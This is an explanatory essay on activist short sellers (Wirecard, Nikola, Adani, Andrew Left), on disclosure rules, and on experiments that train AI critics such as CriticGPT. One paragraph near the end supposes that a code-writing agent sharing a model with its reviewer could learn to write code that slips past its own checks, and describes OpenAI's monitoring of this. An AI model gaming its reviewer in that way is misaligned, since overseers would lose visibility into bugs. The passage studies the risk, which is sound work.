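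On February 24, 2016, two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published a 101-page report on Wirecard under the name Zatarra Research. They accused the company of fraud, money laundering and breaking US restrictions on internet gambling, and valued its shares at €0.00. The share price fell sharply.

BaFin had some reason to be suspicious. Earl and Perring had hidden their names, and *Wirecard Accounting Scandal*, a law article, notes that this was unlawful and that some of their facts were demonstrably wrong. Zatarra's report also carried a disclaimer that it might not include everything they had found. But a critic can behave badly and still be right about the company, and officials pursued the critics much harder than Wirecard. The Star (2020) reports that BaFin and Munich prosecutors, encouraged by Wirecard's lawyers, investigated short sellers for four years, even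 after a UK regulator called their evidence "not sufficient". Earl says in Focus Malaysia's *Germany's long, lonely campaign* that he called BaFin's whistleblower line in January 2017.

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* used internal documents to report suspected forgery at Wirecard's Singapore office. The German regulator BaFin responded in February by banning new short positions in Wirecard for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists. Almost two months before the complaint, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading in Wirecard and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange, so the review did not rule out manipulation.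 Prosecutors dropped the inquiry into the journalists in 2020 after finding no evidence of collusion with investors.

### The missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard attributed much of its profit to partner companies that processed payments where it had no licence. Wirecard's share of the money supposedly sat in trust accounts in Asia. Short sellers couldn't see those accounts, but an auditor could ask the banks about them.

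After the *Financial Times* published more documents in October 2019, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 was real, or that about €1 billion in the trust accounts existed. It concluded that it lacked the documents to decide whether Wirecard had committed fraud.

In June 2020, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were forgeries. Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25, four years and four months after the Zatarra report.

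Earl and Perring were right to call Wirecard a fraud, but its collapse didn't confirm everything in their report. Much of the report was about money laundering, while the missing cash pointed to invented profits. A judge who pays for each claim separately would still have had to investigate the laundering allegations.

Short sellers who were right about Wirecard could easily have lost money on it. The shares traded at around €40 before the Zatarra report and above €190 at their peak in September 2018, so somebody who sold short at €40 would have been down more than €150 a share. By the end of June 2020 the same position would have earned nearly €40 a share, minus four years of borrowing fees, if the seller could afford to keep it open that long. John Hempton of the Australian hedge fund Bronte Capital told GlobalCapital that he was short Wirecard for roughly a decade. Perring also faced criminal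 charges, which the authorities dropped only after four years, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

### Why BaFin sided with Wirecard

BaFin policed share trading directly, but a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), was first responsible for examining companies' accounts. BaFin asked FREP to look into Wirecard in February 2019, and FREP still hadn't finished when the company collapsed. BaFin could therefore act at once against traders it suspected, while it waited for FREP to check whether their accusations were true.

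In November 2020, a review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found weaknesses in the German authorities' independence from companies and government, in how BaFin and FREP monitored the market, and in FREP's examinations. These findings help explain why nobody uncovered the false accounts sooner. They are less useful for judging BaFin's treatment of the critics, because the review did not directly address short selling or market abuse, as ICAEW (2020), an accountants' professional body, points out. ESMA had itself approved the 2019 ban on short selling.

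A German parliamentary inquiry that examined the ban heard that Wirecard's lawyers had told Munich prosecutors that Bloomberg journalists were trying to extort money from the company. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin, which announced the ban within days. No evidence has emerged that the story was true. Wirecard's lawyers also supplied a sworn statement from a former convict named Harris. A spokeswoman for the prosecutors told Reuters that the statement corroborated Wirecard's claim that speculators were unfairly targeting it, but a prosecutor told the inquiry that he had not spoken to Harris.

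The earlier convictions probably made these stories easier to believe. If some of Wirecard's previous critics had manipulated the market, officials could reasonably suspect the next ones. But their suspicion made it easy for the company to defend itself against each new accusation by accusing the critic.

### Nikola

Officials acted much faster against Nikola, an American company developing electric and hydrogen trucks. On September 10, 2020, the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research accused Nikola and its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud. Two days earlier, General Motors had announced a deal for an 11% stake in the company, which many investors took as a sign that Nikola's technology worked.

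Outsiders could check Hindenburg's best-known claim almost at once. In 2018 Nikola had released a video of its truck apparently driving along a desert road. Hindenburg alleged that the truck couldn't drive and that Nikola had towed it to the top of a slope and let it roll. It published messages from a former employee and identified the road, where an investigator put an ordinary car in neutral and it rolled to more than 50 miles an hour. Four days after the accusation, Nikola no longer disputed what the video showed, but it denied misleading anybody because it had never said the truck was moving under its own power.

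Checking other claims required access to the company. For example, Milton had said that Nikola was already producing hydrogen cheaply, and prosecutors later established that it was producing none. Investors couldn't learn this from a video, but the confirmed accusation about the truck gave them a reason to doubt his other statements.

Milton resigned within two weeks. Nikola had complained to the SEC about Hindenburg's report, but the SEC brought a case against Nikola. In December 2021 the company agreed to pay $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2022 a jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities fraud charge. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he remained free while he appealed, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

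Milton's pardon removed his punishment but provided no new evidence about the truck. If a scheme paid critics based on a defendant's current legal status, a pardon could make them lose their reward for an accurate report.

Hindenburg disclosed that it had bet against Nikola, but not how much it stood to make. The shares fell about 11% on the first day, so Hindenburg could have taken a profit two years before the verdict. In the meantime it risked a lawsuit, since Nikola had hired lawyers to consider one.

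### Adani

Hindenburg's accusations against the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate whose businesses include ports and power plants, are still in dispute. On January 24, 2023, Hindenburg alleged in a report that the group had manipulated share prices and falsified accounts for decades. The group denied wrongdoing. Its companies lost about $150 billion in market value, but by July 2024 they were worth only about $30 billion less than before the report, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

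Hindenburg accused Adani companies of using a small company, Adicorp, to pass money to Adani Power without disclosing it. India's securities regulator, SEBI, ruled on this in September 2025. Its *Final order in the matter of Hindenburg Allegations against Adani Group* describes bank records of Adani Ports lending Adicorp a total of 12.82 billion rupees. Adicorp lent every instalment on to Adani Power on the same day or the next, charging 0.2 percentage points more interest than it paid. The companies confirmed the loans.

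SEBI nevertheless found no violation. Indian companies had to disclose "related-party transactions", but the definition in force at the time did not cover loans through an unrelated company such as Adicorp. SEBI widened the definition in 2021 to include deals meant to benefit a related party, but the change did not apply to earlier loans. SEBI also noted that the borrowers had repaid everything with interest before its investigation began. Hindenburg was right that money had passed through Adicorp, but SEBI rejected its conclusion that this was illegal or fraudulent. Whether the accusation counts as true depends on which claim the judge is assessing.

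SEBI reached the same conclusion about two other companies that Hindenburg had named. The orders did not clear the group of Hindenburg's remaining allegations (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 five Adani companies paid about 15 million rupees, less than $200,000, to settle a case over undisclosed related-party transactions and the certification of their auditors (*Sebi settles proceedings against five Adani group firms for Rs 1.5 crore*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

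A week later Gautam Adani, who chairs the group, and several of its companies paid a similar amount to settle a case over whether enough of their shares were in public hands, without admitting or denying the allegations. SEBI separately found no evidence that his brother Vinod controlled the offshore funds in that case, according to Prokerala's *SEBI finds no evidence against Vinod Adani, 11 others* (2026), but The New Indian Express reports that SEBI fined two other men 2 million rupees each. Complaints in 2020 had prompted this investigation, so Hindenburg didn't start it. The settlements are also weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent company might pay such small sums to end a case.

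Hindenburg says at least 40 media investigations have supported or extended its findings. Some are directly relevant, such as reports in August 2023 that Vinod Adani's associates had secretly controlled two funds holding Adani shares. Others concern matters such as the Adani Group's edits to Wikipedia and a proposed coal venture in Myanmar, so the total overstates the independent support for the original accusations.

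### Hindenburg's earnings and SEBI's case against it

Hindenburg made most of its money from Adani through a partner. SEBI, India's market regulator, alleges that Hindenburg gave the American hedge fund manager Mark Kingdon an advance copy of its report two months before publication (Eastern Mirror, *SEBI notice says Hindenburg shared Adani report with client*, 2024). Kingdon's firm then bet against Adani shares through a fund in Mauritius and made $22.25 million, according to SEBI documents cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Hindenburg rejects Indian regulator's claims on Adani short bet* (2024).

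Hindenburg reported in its *Adani Update* that it took in about $4.1 million from this arrangement and $31,000 from a separate bet against Adani bonds. The total was about three cents for every $1,000 of market value the Adani group initially lost. Hindenburg said it might barely break even after legal costs and two years of research. A critic's profit can therefore be tiny compared with the harm of a false accusation or the benefit of a true one.

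In June 2024 SEBI sent Hindenburg a notice alleging that its report contained misleading statements. According to Hindenburg, SEBI objected that the report called an earlier customs case a "scandal" and quoted a banned broker who accused SEBI of taking bribes. Hindenburg presents these objections as trivial, which serves its interests, but SEBI also had a stake because it was judging a critic that had accused it of corruption.

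Hindenburg has since closed. In September 2026 SEBI began hearings to recover profits from trades it suspects relied on advance knowledge of the report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SEBI Presses Ahead Against Hindenburg, Others In Adani Case* (2026). SEBI is also trying to protect assets held in Mauritius so it can recover the money, according to Business Today's *SEBI begins hearings to recover gains linked to Adani Hindenburg trades* (2026). These hearings concern who traded on the report and when, so they won't decide whether its accusations were true.

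### Delays between accusation and confirmation

The table gives the time from each accusation to the first public confirmation of an important fact, and to the main official result.

| Company | Accusation | Confirmation of an important fact | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | February 2016 | Banks disowned the documents after 52 months | Prosecutors arrested the chief executive after 52 months |
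| Nikola | September 2020 | Nikola stopped disputing how the truck moved after 4 days | Jury convicted the founder after 25 months |
| Adani | January 2023 | SEBI published the bank records after 32 months | SEBI found no violation over the Adicorp loans after 32 months |

The most convincing evidence answered a narrow question and came from people other than the short seller. The banks could say whether Wirecard had an account, and Nikola knew whether its truck had an engine running. Hindenburg made its claim about the truck easy to test by identifying the road. Wirecard's critics couldn't make their claims about the trust accounts as easy to test, so they depended on an auditor or regulator with the power to demand records. In the Adani case, bank records showed where the money went but not what the law required.

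A scheme that pays critics only after officials confirm their accusations would have made Wirecard's critics wait more than four years. To a critic who discounts money by 10% for each year of delay, a reward of 100 paid after 52 months is worth about 63 at the start. The critic would also risk officials never confirming the accusation, and would have to pay for any legal defence in the meantime.

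## Court cases against short sellers

US courts have penalised short sellers for false statements about companies and for misleading statements about their own trades. Anyone who checks a short seller's accusation can catch false statements about the company, but they may miss misleading statements about the trades, because the accusation itself can be accurate.

### Lemelson's statements about Ligand

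In 2018 the SEC sued Gregory Lemelson, a hedge-fund adviser who had bet against Ligand Pharmaceuticals in 2014 and attacked the company in reports and interviews. The SEC alleged a scheme that had made him about $1.3 million. In November 2021 a federal jury in Boston found that three of his statements were false and important to investors.

Lemelson made the first statement in a radio interview, where he said that Ligand's investor-relations representative had basically agreed that Promacta, the company's most important drug, was going away. In a written report, he claimed that Viking, a young company to which Ligand had licensed drugs, had not yet consulted its auditors about its accounts. Finally, he wrote that Ligand's shareholders had only $21,000 of tangible equity to protect them against $245 million of debt. Tangible equity is a company's physical and financial assets minus everything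 it owes. Borrowing $245 million also brings in about that much cash, so his comparison made Ligand look much closer to ruin than the loan alone would suggest.

All three statements concerned facts that a witness or document could settle. The SEC had also objected to Lemelson's claim that Ligand was "teetering on the brink of bankruptcy", which is closer to an opinion and was not one of the three. His main argument was that newer hepatitis C treatments would make Promacta obsolete, but jurors had to decide only whether Ligand's representative had agreed with him, not whether he was right. They rejected the SEC's broader claims that he had run a fraudulent scheme and defrauded investors in his own fund.

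The judge fined Lemelson $160,000 in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2023. The fine was about an eighth of the profit the SEC had alleged, and it came almost eight years after his statements.

A payer could copy the jury's method by judging each factual statement separately and not judging forecasts. That would protect critics whose honest predictions turn out to be wrong, but it would also encourage dishonest critics to put their exaggerations into forecasts, such as extreme target prices.

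### The anonymous article about Farmland Partners

In July 2018 a writer calling himself Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha about Farmland Partners, a company that owns farms and rents them out. He alleged that the company was inflating its revenue by lending money to tenants with ties to its managers, and that it risked insolvency. Its shares fell about 39% in a day.

Farmland Partners sued the anonymous author within weeks. He was identified during the case as Quinton Mathews, a Texas researcher whose paying clients included Sabrepoint Capital, a Dallas hedge fund. Farmland Partners accused Sabrepoint of joining a scheme to profit from the article. Sabrepoint denied wrongdoing.

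Mathews settled in June 2021. He acknowledged that the article contained inaccuracies and false allegations, and agreed to pay Farmland Partners several times what he had made from his trades. A defendant may sign such an admission partly to escape an expensive lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than a verdict. But in 2022 a federal judge ruled, without a trial, against shareholders who had sued the company after the article appeared.

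The claim against Sabrepoint took longer. A federal court in Colorado dismissed it because the court had no jurisdiction over the fund, and Farmland Partners sued again in Texas. That case reached the state's Supreme Court in 2025, seven years after the article, when the parties were still arguing over procedure.

Having to repay several times the profit deters few authors if companies rarely spend three years pursuing an anonymous one. A pseudonym also hides the author's record and clients. Readers who knew that a hedge fund was paying the author could have asked what the fund stood to gain.

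### How Andrew Left traded

Andrew Left, who publishes as Citron Research, was one of the best-known activist short sellers. He built his following on early warnings about the property developer China Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015. On June 1, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts and acquitted him on the other four. One conviction was for running a securities fraud scheme, and the other 12 were for securities fraud in particular stocks.

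According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, Andrew Left made at least $21 million from the scheme between March 2018 and October 2023. Schoenberg (2024) reported in *Short-seller Andrew Left accused of illegal trades* that a parallel SEC lawsuit concerns about $20 million in profits and almost two dozen companies.

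Left would take a position in a company and prepare his commentary. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he often used options that expired on the day he published or up to five days later. Such options are cheap because the share price has little time to move, but they can pay well if it moves immediately. He also placed limit orders, which are instructions to trade automatically when a share reaches a chosen price. He then published, often with a dramatic headline and a target price far from the current one, and closed his position as the market reacted.

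In one of the government's main examples, Left bet that shares in the chip company Nvidia would rise. In November 2018 he suggested to a portfolio manager that they "make some fast money" on Nvidia, and asked him to use other analysts' notes to put together a case for buying the shares. Later that morning Left bought call options that expired in three days. He then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia and that the shares, then trading at about $143.64, would reach $165 before they reached $120.

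Less than two hours later, Left sold everything he had bought before the tweet. Nvidia was trading at $150 to $151, about a third of the way to his target, and he made at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next. A follower who bought at $150 and kept the shares, as the target implied, would have lost 4% by then.

Left's forecast was correct. Nvidia passed $165 in March 2019 without first falling to $120, so a scheme that paid for accurate predictions would have rewarded him. The alleged fraud was letting followers think he was betting on $165 when he was ready to sell at $150.

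The government also accused Left of making plainly false statements about his trades. In January 2019 he bet against Roku, which makes streaming devices, and called the company "uninvestible". Prosecutors said he then claimed to be watching Roku "from the side", as if he had no position, and made $700,000 from his short that day, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). On another occasion he called a company a fraud on CNBC and said he had covered only a "small size" of his position. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had already closed most of it that day.

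Prosecutors also alleged that Left hid his dealings with hedge funds. The original indictment described false invoices and payments routed through a third party, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*.

### "May trade" and "will trade"

The government's case against Left relied on contradictions between what he published and what he privately thought and did, and did not depend on his reports being untrue. Regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud, according to *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. The analysis calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on trading instead of false research. In earlier cases, the false statements had usually been about the companies themselves, according to *Activist Trader Andrew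 Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary* (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026).

Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time and had no duty to update readers, according to Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, Dorsey described the prosecutors' answer as "you're saying you may transact, when you know you will transact". Jurors asked for more information about the disclaimer during the trial.

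Whether a short seller says it "may" or "will" cover affects what readers can infer. Suppose a seller announces that a $100 share is worth $50, and has already placed an order to cover at $92. Readers who infer the bet from the target will think the seller is risking money on a 50% fall. In fact the seller takes its profit after an 8% fall, and from then on loses nothing if the accusation collapses. "May cover at any time" is literally true of this seller, but also of one who intends to hold for a year and is only reserving the right to leave early.

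Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth because it misleads through what the speaker leaves out. The government relied on *SEC v. Gallagher*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in New York held that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a duty to tell the whole truth, so hiding a present plan to trade the other way makes the recommendation misleading. This practice is known as scalping.

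A quick exit doesn't prove that short sellers disbelieved their price target. They could sincerely think a share is worth $50 and still cover at $92, because borrowing shares is expensive and a squeeze could wipe out a small firm. Left testified repeatedly that he was "a trader", and Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* quotes him as saying that he believed everything he wrote. So the private messages mattered as much as the timing. A limit order alone is consistent with ordinary caution, but a request to put together a thesis for fast money suggests that the opinion came after the trade.

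### Objections to the verdict

After the verdict, Left wrote on Citron's account, "Not once did anyone say I lied", according to InvestmentNews' *Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud scheme*. But prosecutors had accused him of making false statements about his positions in Roku and in the company he attacked on CNBC. He had made a narrower argument in January 2025, when he asked the court to dismiss the case because he had never published false information about a public company (Law360's *USA v. Left* lists the filing). That argument fits the government's case, which did not depend on such falsehoods.

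Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much these plain falsehoods influenced them compared with the disclaimer or the target prices. If the falsehoods decided the case, other short sellers can stay safe by describing their positions accurately. But if a target price and a quick exit were enough, many common practices are at risk.

Before the trial, according to Fenwick's summary, Left also argued that forcing a commentator to reveal trading plans would be compelled speech, and that readers lost no property because they received the shares or money they had traded for. The trial court rejected both arguments. The property argument overlooks the price at which readers traded, since somebody who pays $150 for a share because of a misleading tweet might not otherwise have bought it at that price. The speech argument is harder to dismiss. The government replied that Left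 had chosen to talk about his positions, so he had to do so without misleading people. On that reasoning, a critic who never mentions a position or a target might owe readers less, which would reward critics for not disclosing their interest.

Carson Block of Muddy Waters objects to how Judge Virginia Phillips instructed the jury on half-truths. He told Institutional Investor that she asked jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed his intention to close positions. Block traces the instruction to the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, which concerned opinions in a registration statement, the formal document a company files before selling shares. He argues that Left had filed no such document and owed no special duty to people who follow finance on Twitter.

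Block would benefit if an appeals court agreed, but he identifies a real difference. Investors reading a registration statement can expect the company to know and reveal the facts behind its opinions, while readers of a tweet by a known short seller should already suspect a financial interest. The court's ruling in *Gallagher* partly weakens this argument, because it applied the duty to a commentator. But it is a trial court ruling and doesn't bind judges in California or on appeal.

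In October 2025 a federal appeals court in the South revived similar charges against traders accused of using social media to sell shares to their followers while misleading them about their own trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026).

The most serious concern for the public is that honest critics will stop publishing. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would "scare them into silence". A short seller with little capital may need to cover soon after publishing, and could now fear prosecution for doing so even when the accusation is true. Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, are less certain, writing that it remains to be seen whether the verdict will discourage reports. They work at Wachtell, a law firm that advises companies, and they present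 the verdict as another tool for companies attacked by short sellers.

Institutional Investor found in August 2026 that some big investors were waiting for the outcome of an appeal before deciding whether to keep backing activist short sellers. Losing that money could silence a critic as effectively as fear of prison. To learn whether either effect is large, someone would have to count short sellers' reports before and after the verdict and adjust for market conditions.

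### The jury's extra conviction

Jurors filled in an outdated verdict form and found Left guilty on an 18th count, lying to a federal agent, which the court had dismissed just before the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that nobody noticed the error when the jury handed the form to the clerk. Left's lawyers asked for a mistrial, and Phillips said she would rule later.

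The jurors convicted Left on a charge that was never part of the trial, so they may not have examined every charge carefully. But they also acquitted him on four counts, so they did distinguish between his trades. The mistake could affect whether the verdict stands, but it doesn't change the evidence about Nvidia or Roku.

Phillips set Left's sentencing for August 31, 2026. The maximum is 25 years in prison for the scheme and 20 for each of the other counts, though defendants often receive far less. Left could appeal only after sentencing, and according to Institutional Investor, he still intended to in the week before the hearing. By then, a trial judge and a jury had accepted the half-truth argument, but no appeals court had reviewed it in his case.

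### New disclaimers

Other short sellers began rewriting their disclaimers soon after Left's indictment in 2024. Muddy Waters had already told readers that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position when it published, and it added "possibly all". Block calls this the "Left Disclosure", as a mild protest against the jury instruction.

Kerrisdale Capital, another short-selling firm, went further by telling readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of a company's shares just before publication and would buy many back immediately afterwards.

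These statements give readers reason to be careful, and they are more accurate than "may trade" if the firm plans to exit immediately. But a firm can attach the same words to every report. If sellers who plan to hold for a year and sellers who plan to hold for an hour both tell readers to expect an immediate exit, readers can't use the disclaimer to tell them apart. The disclaimer protects the firm from a half-truth charge, but the firm still profits just as much from a brief fall in the price.

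A more useful disclosure would give the seller's exit price next to the target. In the earlier example, readers would see both $50 and $92 and could decide which to take seriously. The seller could reasonably object that other traders could buy just above $92, expecting a large buyer to appear soon. Publishing the exit plan a few days later would avoid this, but by then the readers most likely to be misled would have traded.

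### Rules on disclosing and holding positions

European rules go further than American ones in making individual short positions public. Under the EU's Short Selling Regulation, an investor must tell the national regulator when a net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's shares. At 0.5%, the position and the holder's name become public, and the investor must report again at each further 0.1%.

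The reporting thresholds catch large funds more often than small critics. A 0.5% short position is $10 million in a company worth $2 billion, but $400 million in one worth $80 billion, far more than most activists could bet. The EU also measures positions at the end of each day, so a seller who opens and closes a position within the same day never has to report it.

A separate EU law, the Market Abuse Regulation, covers the commentary itself. Its definition of manipulation includes taking a position, voicing an opinion in the media and profiting from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. This comes close to describing Left's method. The regulation requires critics to disclose a conflict but doesn't expressly require an exit price or a minimum holding period. A European court could face the same argument about whether "may trade" is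 enough disclosure.

In the US, the SEC adopted rule 13f-2 in October 2023. It would require investment managers to report large short positions to the SEC each month, and the SEC would publish only the total for each company, without naming the managers. For most listed companies, a manager would have to report if its average short position over the month reached $10 million or 2.5% of the shares. A manager who held a $100 million position at the close of only one day in a month of 20 trading days would average $5 million, below the dollar threshold. The rule counts shares sold short but not options, which Left often used.

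Managers have not yet filed under the rule. In August 2025 a federal appeals court left the rule in place but told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects. The SEC then postponed compliance until January 2028.

The table compares these rules with the new disclaimers and with the proposals from Mitts's group of law professors and from Cohodes.

| Rule or proposal | What readers would learn | Effect on a same-day exit |
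|---|---|---|
| EU public threshold | Holder's name and size of a large short position | None, because the position is gone by the end of the day |
| US rule 13f-2 | Monthly total for each company, without names | None |
| Disclaimers since the Left case | That the firm may or will cover at once | Allowed after a general warning |
| Updates after each change (Mitts and colleagues) | That the seller has covered | Allowed, but readers find out afterwards |
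| Ten-day holding period (Cohodes) | That the seller still holds the position | Forbidden for large positions |

In a 2025 petition quoted by Herzinger and colleagues, Left asked the SEC for a clear rule on whether an investor who predicts a rise must wait for a certain number of days, or for a certain price, before selling. The verdict leaves that question open. Under the government's theory, Left was at fault because his words contradicted his plans, so a commentator who openly announced a plan to sell within two hours might not have committed fraud.

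If Cohodes's ten-day period had applied to all positions, Left's Nvidia trade would have been impossible, because his options expired after three days. If he had bought shares instead, he would have had to keep them when the price fell back to $144 the next day. A holding period reduces the reward for causing a brief price reaction, whereas disclosure only warns people about that reward. But ten days would not have been long enough to learn whether Nvidia was worth $165, which took about four months. Regulators could let short sellers close small positions early to reduce the risk of trapping honest ones in a squeeze, but a dishonest critic could then split a large bet among several accounts.

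## Experiments that train models to write critiques

Courts can take years to decide how to penalize a false accusation, but in reinforcement learning a critic gets a score for every critique, so researchers can train one critic under each reward rule and compare how they behave. Most researchers have used code or mathematics, where they can often check whether an objection was right by running a program or looking up an answer.

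### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 in 2024 to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. Those contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary answer was best, so their ratings were a poor basis for rewarding a critic. To give them something definite to look for, OpenAI had contractors plant bugs in code. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then ranked three AI critiques alongside their own description. Contractors were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly. Critics trained only on rankings of critiques of unaltered code did much worse.

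CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. But ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors, so CriticGPT's special training explains only part of its advantage. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

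In one example, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, which is a real security hole. In the same critique, it warned that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although the task did not require writing to files.

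Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. A designer who audits any critic with planted flaws runs the same risk, because the critic gets no extra reward for finding flaws that the designer never thought to plant.

### A bonus for each extra comment

With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's comments were more often right than ChatGPT's, but it could miss more of the naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure to control how many comments it made. The procedure forces the model to start a new comment by quoting part of the answer, samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. It then adds a bonus for each comment to the reward model's score and picks the critique with the highest total from the 28 produced.

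Suppose one critique scores 3.0 with two comments and another scores 2.4 with five. A bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the shorter critique ahead, 3.2 to 2.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced between two and five comments on average, and the larger ones raised recall but lowered precision. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive training run.

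### People working with CriticGPT

Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques covered more problems than contractors found alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors preferred these joint critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. OpenAI also warns that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

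McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real errors, but persuasive false alarms could account for some of the difference. The 24% applies only to the answers CriticGPT flagged, not to all "flawless" answers.

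CriticGPT-style critiques from an early model made no significant difference when contractors judged harder code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, and they couldn't run either one. McAleese and colleagues suspect the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they sampled many solutions to get a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt.

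### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI later put into everyday use. According to the paper, CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI trained the new reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. It can read a whole project and run its code, while CriticGPT saw one short answer at a time. This let the new reviewer catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms, so giving a critic more information can improve both precision and recall.

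Where the two still conflicted, OpenAI favoured precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It aimed to show a comment only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeded the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug would save an engineer 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10. The comment is worth showing if it is at least 22% likely to be right. If catching the bug would save only 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. The formula excludes nitpicks, such as a misspelling that would waste 2 minutes, even when the reviewer is certain.

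By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer's precision could be higher or lower than that, since an author may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer cases of accepted code later needing a bug fix, which is better evidence that the reviewer was finding real problems, but they don't give a number.

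OpenAI uses a different critic when it trains models to write code. That critic is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because no engineer has to read them. It also gets extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the programmer wanted. But a model that adapts too closely to an oversensitive critic may learn to write needlessly cautious code.

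The deployed reviewer and the code-writing agent are the same underlying model, so the agent could learn to write code that gets past its own checks. To watch for this, OpenAI compares how often authors make changes after the reviewer comments on agent-written code and on human-written code. They made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by the agent and 53% of comments on human-written code. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight is not weakening. However, the test can't detect bugs that the reviewer never mentions, and those are the bugs that would remain if the agent had learned to get past its own checks.

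### Paying for a corrected answer

A critique should help someone fix the work, so a designer might reward the critic based on the revision that follows. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of this idea on school mathematics problems. A solver answered, a critic commented, and the solver tried again. Both were small models with 3 billion parameters, and only the critic was still being trained.

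The first rule gave the critic a reward of 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second rewarded the change, giving 1 for fixing a wrong answer and -1 for ruining a right one. Both rules produced timid critics, which rarely spoiled right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The similarity makes sense because, for any given original answer, the two rewards differ only by a fixed amount that the critic can't affect.

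The third rule gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 otherwise. Training with this rule produced an aggressive critic that fixed more wrong answers but still made right ones wrong.

The rewards help explain this. Suppose an objection fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time and ruins a right one 40% of the time, while approval leaves the answer unchanged. Under the first two rules, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only if the critic is more than 67% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the third, the critic needs to be only 29% sure, because ruining a right answer lowers the reward by just 0.2. Xi and colleagues also found that none of the three rules taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones reliably. As it got better at recognising one kind, it got worse at recognising the other.

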